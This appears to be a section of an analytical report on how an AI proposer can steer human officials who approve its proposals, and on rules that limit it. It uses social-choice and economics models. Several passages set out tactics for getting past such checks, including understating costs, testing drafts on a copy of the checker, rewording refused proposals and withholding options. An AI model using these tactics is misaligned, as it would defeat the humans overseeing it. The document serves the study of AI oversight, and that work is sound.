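| **Official 1** | Yes | No | No |
| **Official 2** | No | Yes | No |
| **Official 3** | No | No | Yes |
| **Officials 4 and 5** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each project passes by three votes to two. Yet officials 1, 2 and 3 each disagree with two of the three decisions, so a majority would rather build nothing than all three projects. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) calls this Anscombe's paradox. A record of past votes wouldn't help these officials, because nobody's view of the library depends on whether the city has built the pool. The panel's preferences form a majority cycle, in which a majority prefers one project to none, two to one, three to two, and none to three. If the proposer had to put all three projects into one proposal, the panel would refuse it.

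### Harmless facts that reveal a secret

An official may remember every earlier approval and still miss a connection. Suppose a city keeps the address of a women's shelter secret, and an AI that handles public-records requests asks an official to approve each release. In March the AI proposes to publish the addresses and floor areas of the sixty buildings the city rents. The list doesn't give any building's purpose, and the official approves it. In June the AI proposes to publish the shelter's accounts with the address removed. The accounts include a cleaning contract for 4,150 square feet, and only one building on the March list has that floor area, so anyone with both documents could work out the shelter's address.

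This is the *mosaic problem*, in which harmless facts reveal a secret when someone combines them. The official in June would have to think of floor area as a clue to an address. The other fact may also come from a newspaper or another agency, so even a complete record of the official's own approvals might not contain it. The city also can't take back what it has published.

A gatekeeper that compares each new release with every earlier one can still miss a secret split across three or more releases. Suppose the secret is a four-digit door code. Someone picks two four-digit numbers at random, then chooses a third so that the last four digits of the sum of all three are the code. Any two of the numbers give no information about the code. Twenty releases contain 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million combinations in all, so tracking combinations is hard even for a history-aware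 gatekeeper.

US government agencies use the mosaic argument to withhold documents that look harmless on their own, and the Supreme Court accepted a form of it in *CIA v. Sims* in 1985. But almost any fact could help expose some secret when combined with others, so an official could use the argument to withhold everything. The argument is most convincing when the official can name the secret and explain how the pieces would expose it.

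### Projects that pay only when finished

Sometimes the official sees the whole plan only when it is too late to gain by refusing. Suppose a project has three stages that cost 40 each, and it is worth 100 if the city finishes it and nothing otherwise. Completing the project loses the city 20 overall.

| Stages already paid for | Cost to finish | Gain from finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | −20 |
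| 1 | 80 | +20 |
| 2 | 40 | +60 |

Once the city has paid for one stage, the official should approve the rest, because the city loses 40 if it stops there and only 20 if it finishes. The official rightly ignores the money already spent and compares what remains to be paid with what the city will get, so this isn't the sunk-cost fallacy.

With $n$ stages that cost $c$ each and a final value of $V$, the official will want to finish after $k$ stages if

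$$V > (n-k)\,c .$$

The proposer's difficulty is getting the first stage approved. By itself it loses 40, so even a short-sighted official who sees this will refuse. It passes only if something hides the loss or exempts the stage from scrutiny. For example, the city might approve any expense below 50 without review. Or the AI might estimate the cost at 30 a stage, which would make the whole project worth 10. By the time the first bill comes in at 40, finishing the project is worth more than abandoning it.

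An auditor who examined the second and third approvals would find both correct. The record of earlier defaults, which protects an official who can't compare a park with a clinic, would have stopped the first stage, but it does damage after a mistaken approval. The finished project is worse than never having started, so the rule forbids completing it, and the city is left with a loss of 40.

### Splitting as an experiment

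Splitting a plan can be good for the gatekeeper. Suppose a reform is equally likely to turn out well, with a value of +10, or badly, with a value of −14. On average it loses 2, so the official refuses to adopt it all at once. But suppose a first stage would reveal which it is, and the city could undo that stage at a total cost of 1. The official can then finish the reform if the news is good and reverse it if the news is bad, which is worth

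$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 4.5$$

on average. The official refuses the whole, accepts it in pieces, and is right both times. Accepting in pieces what one would refuse as a whole is therefore evidence of steering only if the official has learned nothing important in between.

Dewatripont and Roland studied such choices in *The Design of Reform Packages Under Uncertainty*, using a model based on Eastern Europe's move to market economies. They found that gradual reforms can be easier to start than a "big bang", and that reformers should order the steps to create groups that will support the next ones. Gradual reform can also be harder to reverse, because people respond to the early steps by investing.

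These are advantages for a reformer with a good plan, but an untrusted proposer can use them too. Suppose that, after the first stage, local firms invest so heavily that undoing it would cost 16 instead of 1. If the news is bad, the official will finish the reform and lose 14, since reversing it would be worse. The official then completes the reform whether the news is good or bad, and the average value is −2 again. Before approving a trial, an official therefore needs to know how much ending it would cost and whether the proposer can raise that cost.

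In *The Virtues of Gradualism and Legitimacy* (1991), Dewatripont and Roland showed that a government that controls the agenda can threaten to form a different majority later, and so get a majority to approve a plan that hurts that majority over time.

For example, a government needs the consent of two of three equal groups of workers. Its plan takes half a point each from groups 1 and 2 and five points from group 3. If the plan fails, next year the government will offer one point each to two of the groups and take five from the third. Each group is equally likely to be the third, so each expects to lose one point on average. This threat leads groups 1 and 2 to accept the loss of half a point now, although all three groups would have been better off with no reform.

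### Concessions that weaken the gatekeeper

An approval can also make the gatekeeper's next refusal more expensive. Suppose the company behind an AI system offers to process a city's building permits, which would save $1 million over the life of the contract. The official approves, and the city lets its permit clerks go. The company then proposes to raise its fee by $2.5 million and will withdraw if the official refuses. Rebuilding the permit office would cost $3 million, so the official agrees. The city ends up $1.5 million worse off than if it had kept its clerks. The official would have refused a single contract that included both steps.

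The protection that a single consistent gatekeeper has against harmful steering depends on refusal leaving things as they were. Here, refusing the first proposal would have done that, but refusing the second would not. The official would be safe if the company could commit itself to the original fee.

The political scientist James Fearon described the same problem between states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Before the Winter War of 1939, the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland that it considered important for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared that the Soviets would use the new position to demand more. They could not have relied on a Soviet promise not to do so, since nobody could have enforced it.

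Finland looked ahead and refused the first step, which led to war. In later work, Fearon modelled a state that can give up territory in small pieces, and found that it may keep conceding because fighting over any one piece would be worse than losing it. Foresight therefore gives full protection only when refusing the first step does little harm. The permit official, unlike Finland, could have refused and lost only the $1 million saving.

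### When to refuse the first step

The law professor Eugene Volokh uses "slippery slope" for cases where a decision that someone finds appealing makes *others* materially more likely to later make a decision that person opposes. A single official can face this problem too, because the next proposal may go to a successor, or to the same official after they have forgotten the first.

Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* gives an example that combines sunk costs with a group of voters, in a city considering street cameras. Twenty percent of the voters want no cameras, and another 20 percent want them only if the police record over the tapes quickly and don't use face recognition. The other 60 percent want cameras and would also like face recognition and a permanent archive. But in each of the two groups that like cameras, 30 percent think they are too expensive.

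| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Full system, before the city has any cameras | 42% |
| Basic cameras | 56% |
| Upgrade to the full system, once the cameras are up | 60% |

The full system would lose as a single proposal but wins in two steps, because the first vote pays for the cameras and so removes the objection to their cost. The voters who want only basic cameras could prevent this by voting against the first step. Support for that step would then fall from 56 to 42 percent, but these voters would lose the basic cameras they wanted. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency.

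Whether to stop at the first step depends on what the step is worth and on how much it raises the risk of the next one. If the first step gains $g$, the second would then lose $L$, and approving the first raises the probability of the second by $p$, a farsighted official should refuse when

$$p\,L > g .$$

In the Eastside case, $g$ is 1 and $L$ is 11. The official should keep the branch open if closing it raises the chance of a bus cut by more than one in eleven, or about 9 percent. If the official will certainly rule on the bus route and remember the branch, $p$ is zero and the official can approve the closure.

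Volokh thinks slippery slopes are unlikely if voters are fully rational, have unlimited time, and like policies less the further they are from a single favourite. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022) describes how the last condition can fail. Some people want marijuana to stay legal, but if there has to be a ban, they would rather have strict enforcement than a law people openly break. Suppose 40 percent of voters think this way, 30 percent want a mild ban and like a strict one least, and 30 percent want a strict ban and like legality least. A mild ban beats legality with 60 percent of the vote, and a strict ban then beats the mild one with 70 percent, even though 70 percent of voters prefer legality to the strict ban.

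A barrier that blocks the second step can make the first one safe. Volokh suggests the city could buy cameras that don't work with face-recognition technology. Constitutional rights can have the same effect, since people who trust the courts to prevent a total ban on guns have less reason to oppose registration. Where there is no barrier, he thinks it makes some sense to presume against even minor proposals from groups known to want much more. This presumption is suitable for a gatekeeper dealing with an untrusted proposer, though the gatekeeper will reject some good first steps.

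Evidence that slippery slopes occur in practice is hard to find. Volokh notes that confiscation followed gun registration in England, New York City and Australia, but adds that we can't be sure registration helped cause it. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, likewise claim only that one step tends to make the next more likely.

A first step can also make the next one less likely. Buisseret and Bernhardt cite Britain's Second Reform Act of 1867, in which a Conservative government gave the vote to part of the working class. One historian argued that this postponed further reform for nearly twenty years. In their model, a proposer who dislikes reform may offer a small reform now so that a future gatekeeper will be less dissatisfied and harder to persuade to accept a drastic one. An official who refuses every first step would lose this protection against drastic change as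 well.

### Bundling

Bundling is the reverse tactic, in which the proposer combines several matters into one proposal so that the gatekeeper, to get something it wants, must also approve something it would refuse alone. Suppose an application for a state grant is worth +5 to the city, and a software contract that the AI favours is worth −3. The official would refuse the contract alone but approves the two together because their combined value is +2.

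A consistent official who understands the whole package can't end up worse off than under the default in this way. The AI can attach at most 5 points of harm to the grant application, since the official would refuse anything more. As in the setter model, the AI can take the whole gain.

A panel has no such floor. Suppose there are six possible projects, two in each of three officials' districts. Each project is worth 3 to its own district and costs each of the other two districts 2. Every project would lose by two votes to one if it came up alone. The proposer instead offers them in pairs:

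| | Official 1 | Official 2 | Official 3 | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects in districts 1 and 2 | +1 | +1 | −4 | 1 and 2 |
| Projects in districts 2 and 3 | −4 | +1 | +1 | 2 and 3 |
| Projects in districts 1 and 3 | +1 | −4 | +1 | 1 and 3 |
| **All six projects** | −2 | −2 | −2 | Nobody |

Short-sighted officials approve all three pairs of projects, and every district loses. They would have refused the six projects if offered one at a time or as a single package, so the proposer succeeds by choosing the right package size. Marengo and Settepanella (2012), in *Social choice among complex objects*, call the ability to form packages "object construction power". They argue that it is stronger than control over the order of votes, because whoever forms the packages can create or remove majority cycles.

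Side payments make a panel even easier to win over. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of their paper on agenda control, shows that their result on dividing money holds for any question to which the proposer can attach transfers. In equilibrium the proposer pays no one, because each official knows that if they hold out, the proposer can buy other officials' votes at their expense, as with Dewatripont and Roland's government. Adding unrelated matters can serve the same purpose without transfers, by giving the proposer the three dimensions it needs against farsighted voters.

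Adding a provision can also sink a proposal. In August 1846 President Polk asked Congress for $2 million to help negotiate a territorial settlement with Mexico. The House voted to attach the Wilmot Proviso, which banned slavery in any land acquired. Using the political scientist William Riker's reconstruction of what 172 members wanted, Brams and colleagues calculated that the money without the ban would have beaten no action by about 130 votes to 42, but no action would have beaten the money with the ban by 107 to 65. Opponents of a measure can exploit this only if they are allowed to amend it. A gatekeeper that can only approve or refuse cannot do so, and the proposer can leave out anything that would lose it votes.

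A ban on bundling would block some good plans. If a bridge and its approach road are each worth −1 alone but +10 together, an official who judges them one at a time will refuse both. Marengo and Settepanella found a general trade-off between deciding on small pieces and deciding on large packages. When a group decides on small pieces, it is more likely to get stuck at an outcome that no single change improves, and the starting point and the agenda determine which one. Large packages leave less room for such manipulation, but they create more cycles and take longer to compare.

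The Eastside and bridge examples suggest keeping matters together when the value of one depends on the other, and the grant example suggests separating independent matters. A proposer who chooses how to group matters can do the opposite in both cases.

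## What does the proposer gain from knowing more than the gatekeeper?

In the setter model, the official knows what every proposal would do, and the proposer's only advantage is that nobody else can make proposals. A real proposer has usually also studied its plan for longer than the official who must approve it. An official who can't judge the plan has to decide how far to trust the proposer who chose it.

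### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate both investigate possible projects. If the superior learns what the projects are worth, she chooses her favourite. If she learns nothing, she approves whatever the subordinate recommends, since picking a project blindly could turn out much worse. The subordinate then has real authority, although the superior keeps the right to refuse.

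Suppose the best project would be worth $10 million to a city, and the AI's favourite would be worth $6 million on average. The AI always knows which project is which. If the official also finds this out in half of all cases, the city gains $8 million on average. If an overloaded official finds out in only a tenth of cases, the average gain falls to $6.4 million, and the AI in effect makes nine out of ten decisions.

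Aghion and Tirole argue that some overload can be good for an organisation, because subordinates work harder to find projects when their superior is less likely to overrule them. A superior with too many people to supervise can't interfere much, whereas one who only promised to stay out of the office would be tempted to return. This benefit is probably smaller with an AI that can draft a hundred plans overnight, since it needs little encouragement to look for them.

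Urgency also gives the subordinate real authority. In one version of the model, the superior can investigate only after receiving a proposal, and the city forgoes the project's benefits while she does. Let $c$ be the value of the subordinate's favourite as a share of the value of the superior's, $h$ the chance per day that an investigation succeeds, and $T$ the number of days for which the project would be useful. Leaving out interest, the superior approves without checking if

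$$\frac{c}{1-c} \ge hT .$$

With $c = 0.6$ and $h = 0.1$, the superior doesn't check any project that would be useful for 15 days or less. A proposer who chooses when to submit may therefore avoid scrutiny by submitting late. Aghion and Tirole add that submitting late could make the superior suspicious, because a subordinate has no reason to wait with a project the superior would like.

Blind approval makes sense in this model because the subordinate's favourite is, on average, better for the superior than doing nothing. That may not be true of an untrusted proposer's favourite, especially if the proposer has many options.

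### The cherry-picking trap

In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga study a gatekeeper who sees one proposal but not the list it came from. In their main example, adapted here to a city, the AI finds $K$ workable changes to the budget and proposes one to an official, who knows $K$ but not what the other changes were. The default is worth 0 to both sides. Each change is worth $x$ to the AI and $2 - x$ to the official, so both gain from any change with $x$ below 2.

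The values of $x$ are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1. A typical change is therefore good for the official, and 86 percent of changes benefit both sides. An official who can't evaluate anything should approve a randomly chosen change.

But the AI picks the change with the highest $x$. The average value of the highest of $K$ draws is

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{K} .$$

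To see why, imagine $K$ light bulbs that each last a year on average, where a working bulb is equally likely to fail at any age. The first failure comes after $1/K$ of a year on average, the next after another $1/(K-1)$, and so on, until only one bulb is left, which lasts one more year on average. The highest draw corresponds to the bulb that lasts longest.

| Options on the AI's list | Average $x$ of the AI's favourite | Official's average gain from approving |
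|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 2.08 | −0.08 |
| 8 | 2.72 | −0.72 |

An official who can never evaluate a proposal should approve it if the AI had three or fewer options and refuse it if the AI had four or more. If the official can always evaluate proposals, a longer list only helps, because the AI is more likely to find an option that is good for both of them.

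The trap appears when the official can evaluate a proposal with some probability $\lambda$, and the AI doesn't know in advance whether they will be able to. Take eight options and $\lambda = 1/4$, and suppose the official approves everything they can't evaluate. Suppose also that the AI's favourite option is worth 2.7 to it but harms the official, and that its favourite among the changes good for both is worth 1.8. The AI will propose the harmful option, because it passes three times in four, for an average gain of 2.025, which is more than the certain 1.8 from the other. The AI would do this so often that blind approval would leave the official worse off on average than the default.

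If the official instead refuses everything they can't evaluate, harmful changes never pass. The AI then proposes only changes that are good for both itself and the official, so the official would do better to approve them.

In the only equilibrium, the official approves about 17 percent of the proposals they can't evaluate. A good change passes about 38 percent of the time and a harmful one about 13 percent. The AI proposes a harmful change only if it would gain at least about three times as much as from the best acceptable one. As a result, 84 percent of its proposals would benefit both sides, yet the official approves only 34 percent of all proposals. Harmful changes still take effect in about 2 percent of cases.

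Each change in this example is worth 2 in total, $x$ to the AI and $2 - x$ to the official, so each refusal of a good change wastes 2. The official can't avoid the waste by trusting the AI more, because the AI would respond with more harmful proposals. Ali, Mihm and Siga compare this equilibrium with two other ways of picking the proposal:

| Who picks the proposal | AI's average gain | Official's average gain | Share approved |
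|---|---|---|---|
| The AI, freely | 0.58 | 0.10 | 34% |
| The AI, bound to propose only changes good for both | 1.47 | 0.53 | Nearly 100% |
| A lottery among the eight changes | 0.90 | 1.03 | 97% |

Even the AI gains about 55 percent more from the lottery than from choosing freely, because the official no longer has a reason to be suspicious. But the lottery works only if the average change on the list is good for the official. An untrusted AI that compiles the list could fill it with harmful changes before the draw.

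### When ignorance protects the official, and when it doesn't

In the parks budget example, the official's ignorance can reduce the proposer's power. The default is $0, the official's ideal is $10 million, and the proposer's ideal is $30 million. A fully informed official approves $20 million. Suppose instead that the official often can't work out what a parks plan will cost, and that the AI proposer can find a workable plan at almost any level of spending.

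The AI still nearly always proposes a plan that costs just under $20 million. When the official can't evaluate the plan, they approve it with a probability $a$ that makes the AI's average gain the same from a $20 million plan as from a $30 million one:

$$20\,[\lambda + (1-\lambda)a] = 30\,(1-\lambda)a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a = \frac{2\lambda}{1-\lambda} .$$

If the official can evaluate one plan in ten, they approve 22 percent of the others, and 30 percent of all plans pass. The AI's average gain falls from 20 to 6. If the official can evaluate one plan in three, they can approve all the others without evaluating them, because the AI no longer gains by asking for $30 million.

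The AI therefore has a reason to help the official understand its plans. Ali, Mihm and Siga prove that both sides gain from a better-informed gatekeeper up to the point where the gatekeeper approves everything it can't evaluate. Beyond that point, more understanding helps the gatekeeper and hurts the proposer. They suggest that the shared gain is one reason lobbyists spend so much on educating regulators. "Better-informed" here means better able to judge the proposal, so a persuasive summary written by the AI doesn't count.

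An official who could make a binding promise would do better still. Suppose the AI can find a plan for any dollar amount and $\lambda$ is 1/4. The official should then approve a plan they can evaluate only if it costs $10 million, and approve one in six of the plans they can't evaluate. Under this policy, the AI does as well by proposing $10 million as by trying for $30 million. The city gets the official's ideal budget 37.5 percent of the time, and no parks budget otherwise. The policy is hard to stick to because the official must refuse even a $12 million plan that they can see is good.

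A more capable proposer can make both sides worse off. In another version of the model, the AI searches for changes over time, and both sides lose from delay. Ali, Mihm and Siga calculate that if the AI doubles its rate of finding changes from three to six per period, its average gain falls by 44 percent and the official's by 35 percent. At the lower rate, the AI settles for fairly modest changes and the official approves them unseen. When the AI finds changes faster, it can wait for ones that are better for itself, so the official starts refusing.

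In Aghion and Tirole's model, scrutiny discourages a subordinate from looking for projects because an informed superior replaces the subordinate's project with her own. A gatekeeper that can only approve or refuse has no project to substitute. If it understands few proposals to begin with, understanding slightly more leads it to approve more of them, which gives the proposer more reason to look for good ones.

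The evidence for the trap is mostly anecdotal. Ali, Mihm and Siga cite the US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919. Woodrow Wilson had negotiated the treaty without consulting the Senate, and critics suspected that its promise of mutual defence was a ploy to take authority from Congress. Senators also objected to the treaty's substance, so we can't tell from this case how many would have approved the same text from someone they trusted.

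The official's protection in this model also depends on the AI having only one chance to make a proposal. The AI avoids harmful proposals because a refusal would make it lose a good change that the official might have approved. If the AI can try again after a refusal, it loses less by asking for too much.

### When the best-looking option disappoints

The official in the last model either understands a proposal perfectly or learns nothing about it. Real checkers usually form an estimate that may be somewhat too high or too low. Even if these errors average out to zero across all options, the estimate for an option that someone chose because its estimate was high will be too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

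Suppose three options are each worth 0, and the estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 30 options the average disappointment is about 2.0, and with 100 it is about 2.5.

The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction fixed a simulation error, which raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart. In that case, the decision-maker picks the best of the three options 73 percent of the time.

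The single proposal a gatekeeper sees may be the winner of such a contest. Suppose every option the AI has would leave the city worse off by 1. The official's estimates have a standard error of 1, and the official approves anything that looks better than the default. The AI can predict those estimates, perhaps because it has a copy of the official's scoring software, and it submits the option with the highest score.

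| Options the AI scores first | Chance that the official approves a harmful change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 30 | 99% |

The official has made only one decision, and the AI need not have meant any harm. It may have forwarded its highest-scoring draft because it believed the score was a good guide.

A standard remedy is to treat high estimates with suspicion in proportion to how unreliable they are. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes Smith and Winkler's approach as hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In the simplest case, the true values of the options vary around an average $m$ with variance $\tau^2$, and the estimates have error variance $\sigma^2$. The official replaces an estimate $y$ with

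$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(y - m) .$$

If the options vary as much as the errors do, an estimate 2 above the average becomes 1 above it. If the official knows that all the AI's options are worth −1, then $\tau$ is zero and no score will change the official's mind.

This correction works however many options the AI had, as long as it chose among them by score alone and the official is right about $m$, $\tau$ and $\sigma$. It fails if the AI knows more about the true values than the official does. An untrusted AI with that knowledge can submit the draft that is worst for the city from among thirty that would all score about 2.

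### Asking until the checker makes a mistake

A proposer who can't predict the checker's mistakes can wait for one to happen. If an official wrongly approves 1 percent of harmful proposals, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful approval in 100 tries is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\% .$$

If a gatekeeper has an independent 1 percent chance of approving each of an AI's proposals, the chance that it approves at least one reaches 50 percent after 69 tries. Software that always gives the same answer to the same text would keep refusing an identical proposal, but the AI can reword it. If the AI also learns from refusals, it may need fewer attempts.

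Statisticians face the same problem when they test many hypotheses one after another. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) points out that researchers have no control over the number of false discoveries if they set the standard for each test without regard to how many others they run. A gatekeeper can borrow statisticians' methods by presuming that every proposal is harmful and approving it only if the evidence against that presumption is strong enough. A wrongful approval then corresponds to a false discovery.

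In *alpha-spending*, the gatekeeper starts with a total allowance for error, $\alpha$, and gives submission number $i$ a share $\alpha_i$ of it, such that

$$\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \dots \le \alpha .$$

The gatekeeper tests each submission strictly enough that a harmful proposal would pass with probability at most $\alpha_i$. The chance of ever approving a harmful proposal is at most the sum of these limits, which doesn't exceed $\alpha$. The errors don't have to be independent. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) explains that it is enough for each limit to hold whatever the results of the earlier tests. The guarantee therefore still holds if the proposer reacts to refusals.

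If the gatekeeper knows that there will be at most 100 submissions, it can allow each one a hundredth of the total, $\alpha$. If the number is unknown, the shares have to shrink. For example, the gatekeeper could set the $i$-th share to $\alpha_i = \alpha / [i(i+1)]$, because these shares never add up to more than $\alpha$, however many submissions there are.

The cost is that good proposals also become harder to approve. Suppose the total allowance is 5 percent, and a good proposal typically scores three standard errors higher than a harmful one:

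| Submission | Chance of approval if harmful | Chance of approval if good |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 85% |
| 10th | 0.045% | 38% |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 8% |

*Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) uses the term "alpha-death" for the end of this process, when the standard has become so strict that almost nothing can pass. An untrusted proposer could cause this on purpose by submitting a hundred worthless plans, after which the city could hardly approve a good one. If several proposers share one allowance, any one of them can use it all up. Separate allowances prevent this, but they raise the total risk unless the gatekeeper makes each one smaller.

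Foster and Stine, in *Alpha-Investing*, proposed a more forgiving method in which successful tests replenish the allowance. Let $W_j$ be what remains after test $j$. In the version set out by *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016), it changes as follows:

$$W_j = \begin{cases} W_{j-1} + b & \text{after an approval,} \\[4pt] W_{j-1} - \dfrac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j} & \text{after a refusal,} \end{cases}$$

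where $b$ is a fixed reward. A gatekeeper who starts with 5 percentage points and tests each proposal at the 1 percent level can afford four refusals in a row. If an approval adds another 5 points, it pays for about four more. A proposer with many good ideas can therefore continue indefinitely.

In exchange, the gatekeeper gets a weaker guarantee. Alpha-investing limits the expected number of wrongful approvals relative to the expected number of all approvals. A researcher may accept five false discoveries in a hundred, but five wrongful approvals may be far too many for a gatekeeper. A proposer can also keep the ratio low by submitting many routine changes that are obviously good. Approvals of these changes restore the allowance that the proposer needs for harmful attempts.

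Neither method helps if the gatekeeper relies on the wrong error rate. A checker might wrongly approve 1 percent of harmful proposals on average but nearly all of those written in a certain way. An untrusted proposer will look for that way of writing, so $\alpha_i$ has to limit the error rate for the most deceptive proposal the proposer can produce. Testing the checker on typical proposals doesn't reveal this rate.

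Counting submissions isn't enough if the proposer can test drafts in private. If it scores thirty drafts on a copy of the gatekeeper and submits the best one, the gatekeeper counts one attempt instead of thirty.

### Options that never reach the gatekeeper

The AI may also discard the draft that the official would have liked best. The official can judge every submission correctly and still never learn that this draft existed.

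In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) treat this kind of agenda control as one of three ways AI can reduce people's power over collective decisions. The other two are replacing the people who decide and joining the group that decides. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

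A *decisive coalition* is a set of members who can together settle a choice whatever the others want. It is minimal if removing any one member would end this power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and the mix of humans and AI systems in them. Their model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice.

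On a panel of three city officials who vote by majority, any two officials form a minimal decisive coalition. Suppose an AI takes over choosing what the panel votes on. Any two officials can still settle every vote, so someone who looked only at the votes would see no change. But two officials can no longer adopt a plan that the AI withholds. Across all the plans the city could adopt, the smallest coalition that can bring about a change is now two officials and the AI.

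An observer can detect this shift only by knowing about plans that never came to a vote. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this control "practically invisible" because people don't know about the options the AI leaves out. Moon and Boudreaux report that existing evaluations don't assess such effects on human decision-making, and they urge researchers to design tests that do. RAND is developing "agency audits" for this purpose. The model describes what to measure, but it doesn't yet show how much control any actual AI system has over an agenda.

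Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations. The override rate is a poor measure of who has real authority, though it may show that officials have stopped checking. In the setter model, a well-informed proposer is never refused, while in the example with eight options, the official refuses two-thirds of the proposals even though most are good. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who counts how often superiors overrule subordinates must correct for self-censorship, since subordinates don't propose projects they expect to fail.

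An official who knows that a better plan is missing can complain, ask for another proposal or try to change the rules, but has no reason to do so without having heard of the plan. Knowing about the plan doesn't guarantee getting it. In the library example, the official knew the right budget and still couldn't get it.

Boudreaux writes down his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. City staff could do the same before they read an AI's proposals. They would then notice if the AI had left out a plan they had thought of, but not if it had left out a plan that only it had found.

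## Which rules of procedure limit the proposer?

A city that can't make its officials better judges of proposals can still limit the proposer by changing the rules for making proposals. The rules that do this all have drawbacks, and several work only for a panel.

### A final vote on the whole

The simplest rule adds a final vote in which the panel chooses between the accumulated result and the original default, $x_0$. The process can then end only at $x_0$ or at something in $A(x_0)$, because anything else loses that vote.

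In the four-budget example, the AI led three officials from z through y and x to w. In a final vote between w and z, all three would choose z. A majority also prefers z to x, so only y would beat z in a final vote. The AI therefore does best to make a single offer, y, whether or not the officials look ahead.

In the three-department example, the AI took $87 million of the departments' $90 million in three votes. With a final vote, it must leave two officials with more than the $30 million each began with. If budgets are set in whole millions, its project then gets at most $28 million, though the third department can still lose everything. A final vote also doesn't prevent mild steering, since a $20 million parks budget passes against a default of 0 as easily in the final vote as it did in the first.

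This protection works only if there are no later rounds. Suppose the city repeats the process every year, starting each time from the previous year's result. The AI can move short-sighted officials from z to y in the first year, to x in the second and to w in the third, and each result passes its own final vote. The city could compare every result with the first year's budget instead, but that budget becomes a worse default as prices and needs change, as Oregon's 1916 tax base did.

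The steps must also be reversible. If restoring $x_0$ would cost the official $R$, the official approves the final result whenever

$$u(x_T) \ge u(x_0) - R ,$$

so a loss of up to $R$ can pass. In the building-permit example, the city ended $1.5 million worse off, but rebuilding the permit office would have cost $3 million, so a final vote would have changed nothing. The rule suits a draft budget, where no change takes effect until the end. The cost is delay, because a useful change approved in January has to wait for the rest.

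The US Congress stops deliberating on a matter once a proposal wins a final vote, but the EU's Council of Ministers reaches more than 80 percent of its decisions without one, as Anesi and Seidmann (2014) note in *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*. In their model of committees like the Council, discussion ends when nobody is willing and able to amend the current draft.

### No fixed last round

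Letting discussion run until it stops by itself can protect a farsighted panel. Suppose the AI may keep proposing changes to the four-budget panel for as long as it likes, and a budget takes effect only when the AI has no further change that it wants and can get approved. Under Anesi and Seidmann's rules, this is what happens from each default:

| Current default | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
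| w | Stays | It is the AI's favourite |
| x | Becomes w | Officials 1 and 3 prefer w to x |
| y | Stays | Moving to x would lead to w, and officials 2 and 3 prefer y to w |
| z | Becomes y | Officials 2 and 3 prefer y to z, and y will last |

The panel starts at z and ends with y, whereas equally farsighted officials ended with w when there were three rounds and the last was known. Accepting x is safe in a known last round because the AI has no time left to move on to w. Officials 1 and 2 therefore let the AI replace y with x, and the panel no longer resists in the earlier rounds. A fixed last round works like a promise not to ask again, which an adaptive proposer could not otherwise make.

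Diermeier and Fong (2007), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, found the same effect when legislators divide money. Three legislators share $10 in whole dollars. The default split is $3, $3 and $4, and only the first legislator can make proposals. If only one offer is allowed, the first takes $7, gives the third nothing and leaves the second with $3, so the second loses nothing by agreeing.

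If the first legislator is almost certain to get another chance to propose, the second refuses this offer. Accepting it would leave the third legislator with nothing, and the first could then win the third's vote without giving up any money and take the whole $10. The second therefore protects the third's share, and the three receive $4, $3 and $3. The first legislator gains $1 instead of $4, and would rather give up the right to reconsider.

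Diermeier and Fong proved that, in their model, a majority that includes the proposer always likes the final outcome at least as well as the original default. Legislators therefore get the protection that a final vote against the original default would give, without holding one. The proof assumes that the number of policies is finite, that legislators respond only to the current default and not to its history, and that no one uses random strategies. They call the first assumption critical to their main results. In the money game, they found other equilibria in which a proposer who randomises eventually gets everything, though they argue that these disappear if the legislature must first agree to take up the subject.

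Indifferent voters can break the guarantee when several members make proposals. In an example from Anesi and Seidmann, three members start with plan A and can replace it with B or C:

| | Preferences |
|---|---|
| Member 1 | C, then B, then A |
| Member 2 | A, then B and C equally |
| Member 3 | A and B equally, then C |

Member 1 proposes C. Everyone expects that if C fails, the panel will move to B, because member 1 wants B and member 3 doesn't mind it. Member 2 considers C as good as B and therefore votes for C. The panel ends up with C, although members 2 and 3 both prefer the plan they started with. This can happen only if some member is indifferent between two plans.

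Anesi and Seidmann (2012) found that when every member must agree, the chance to amend later does not change the outcome. Each member can already keep the default by refusing.

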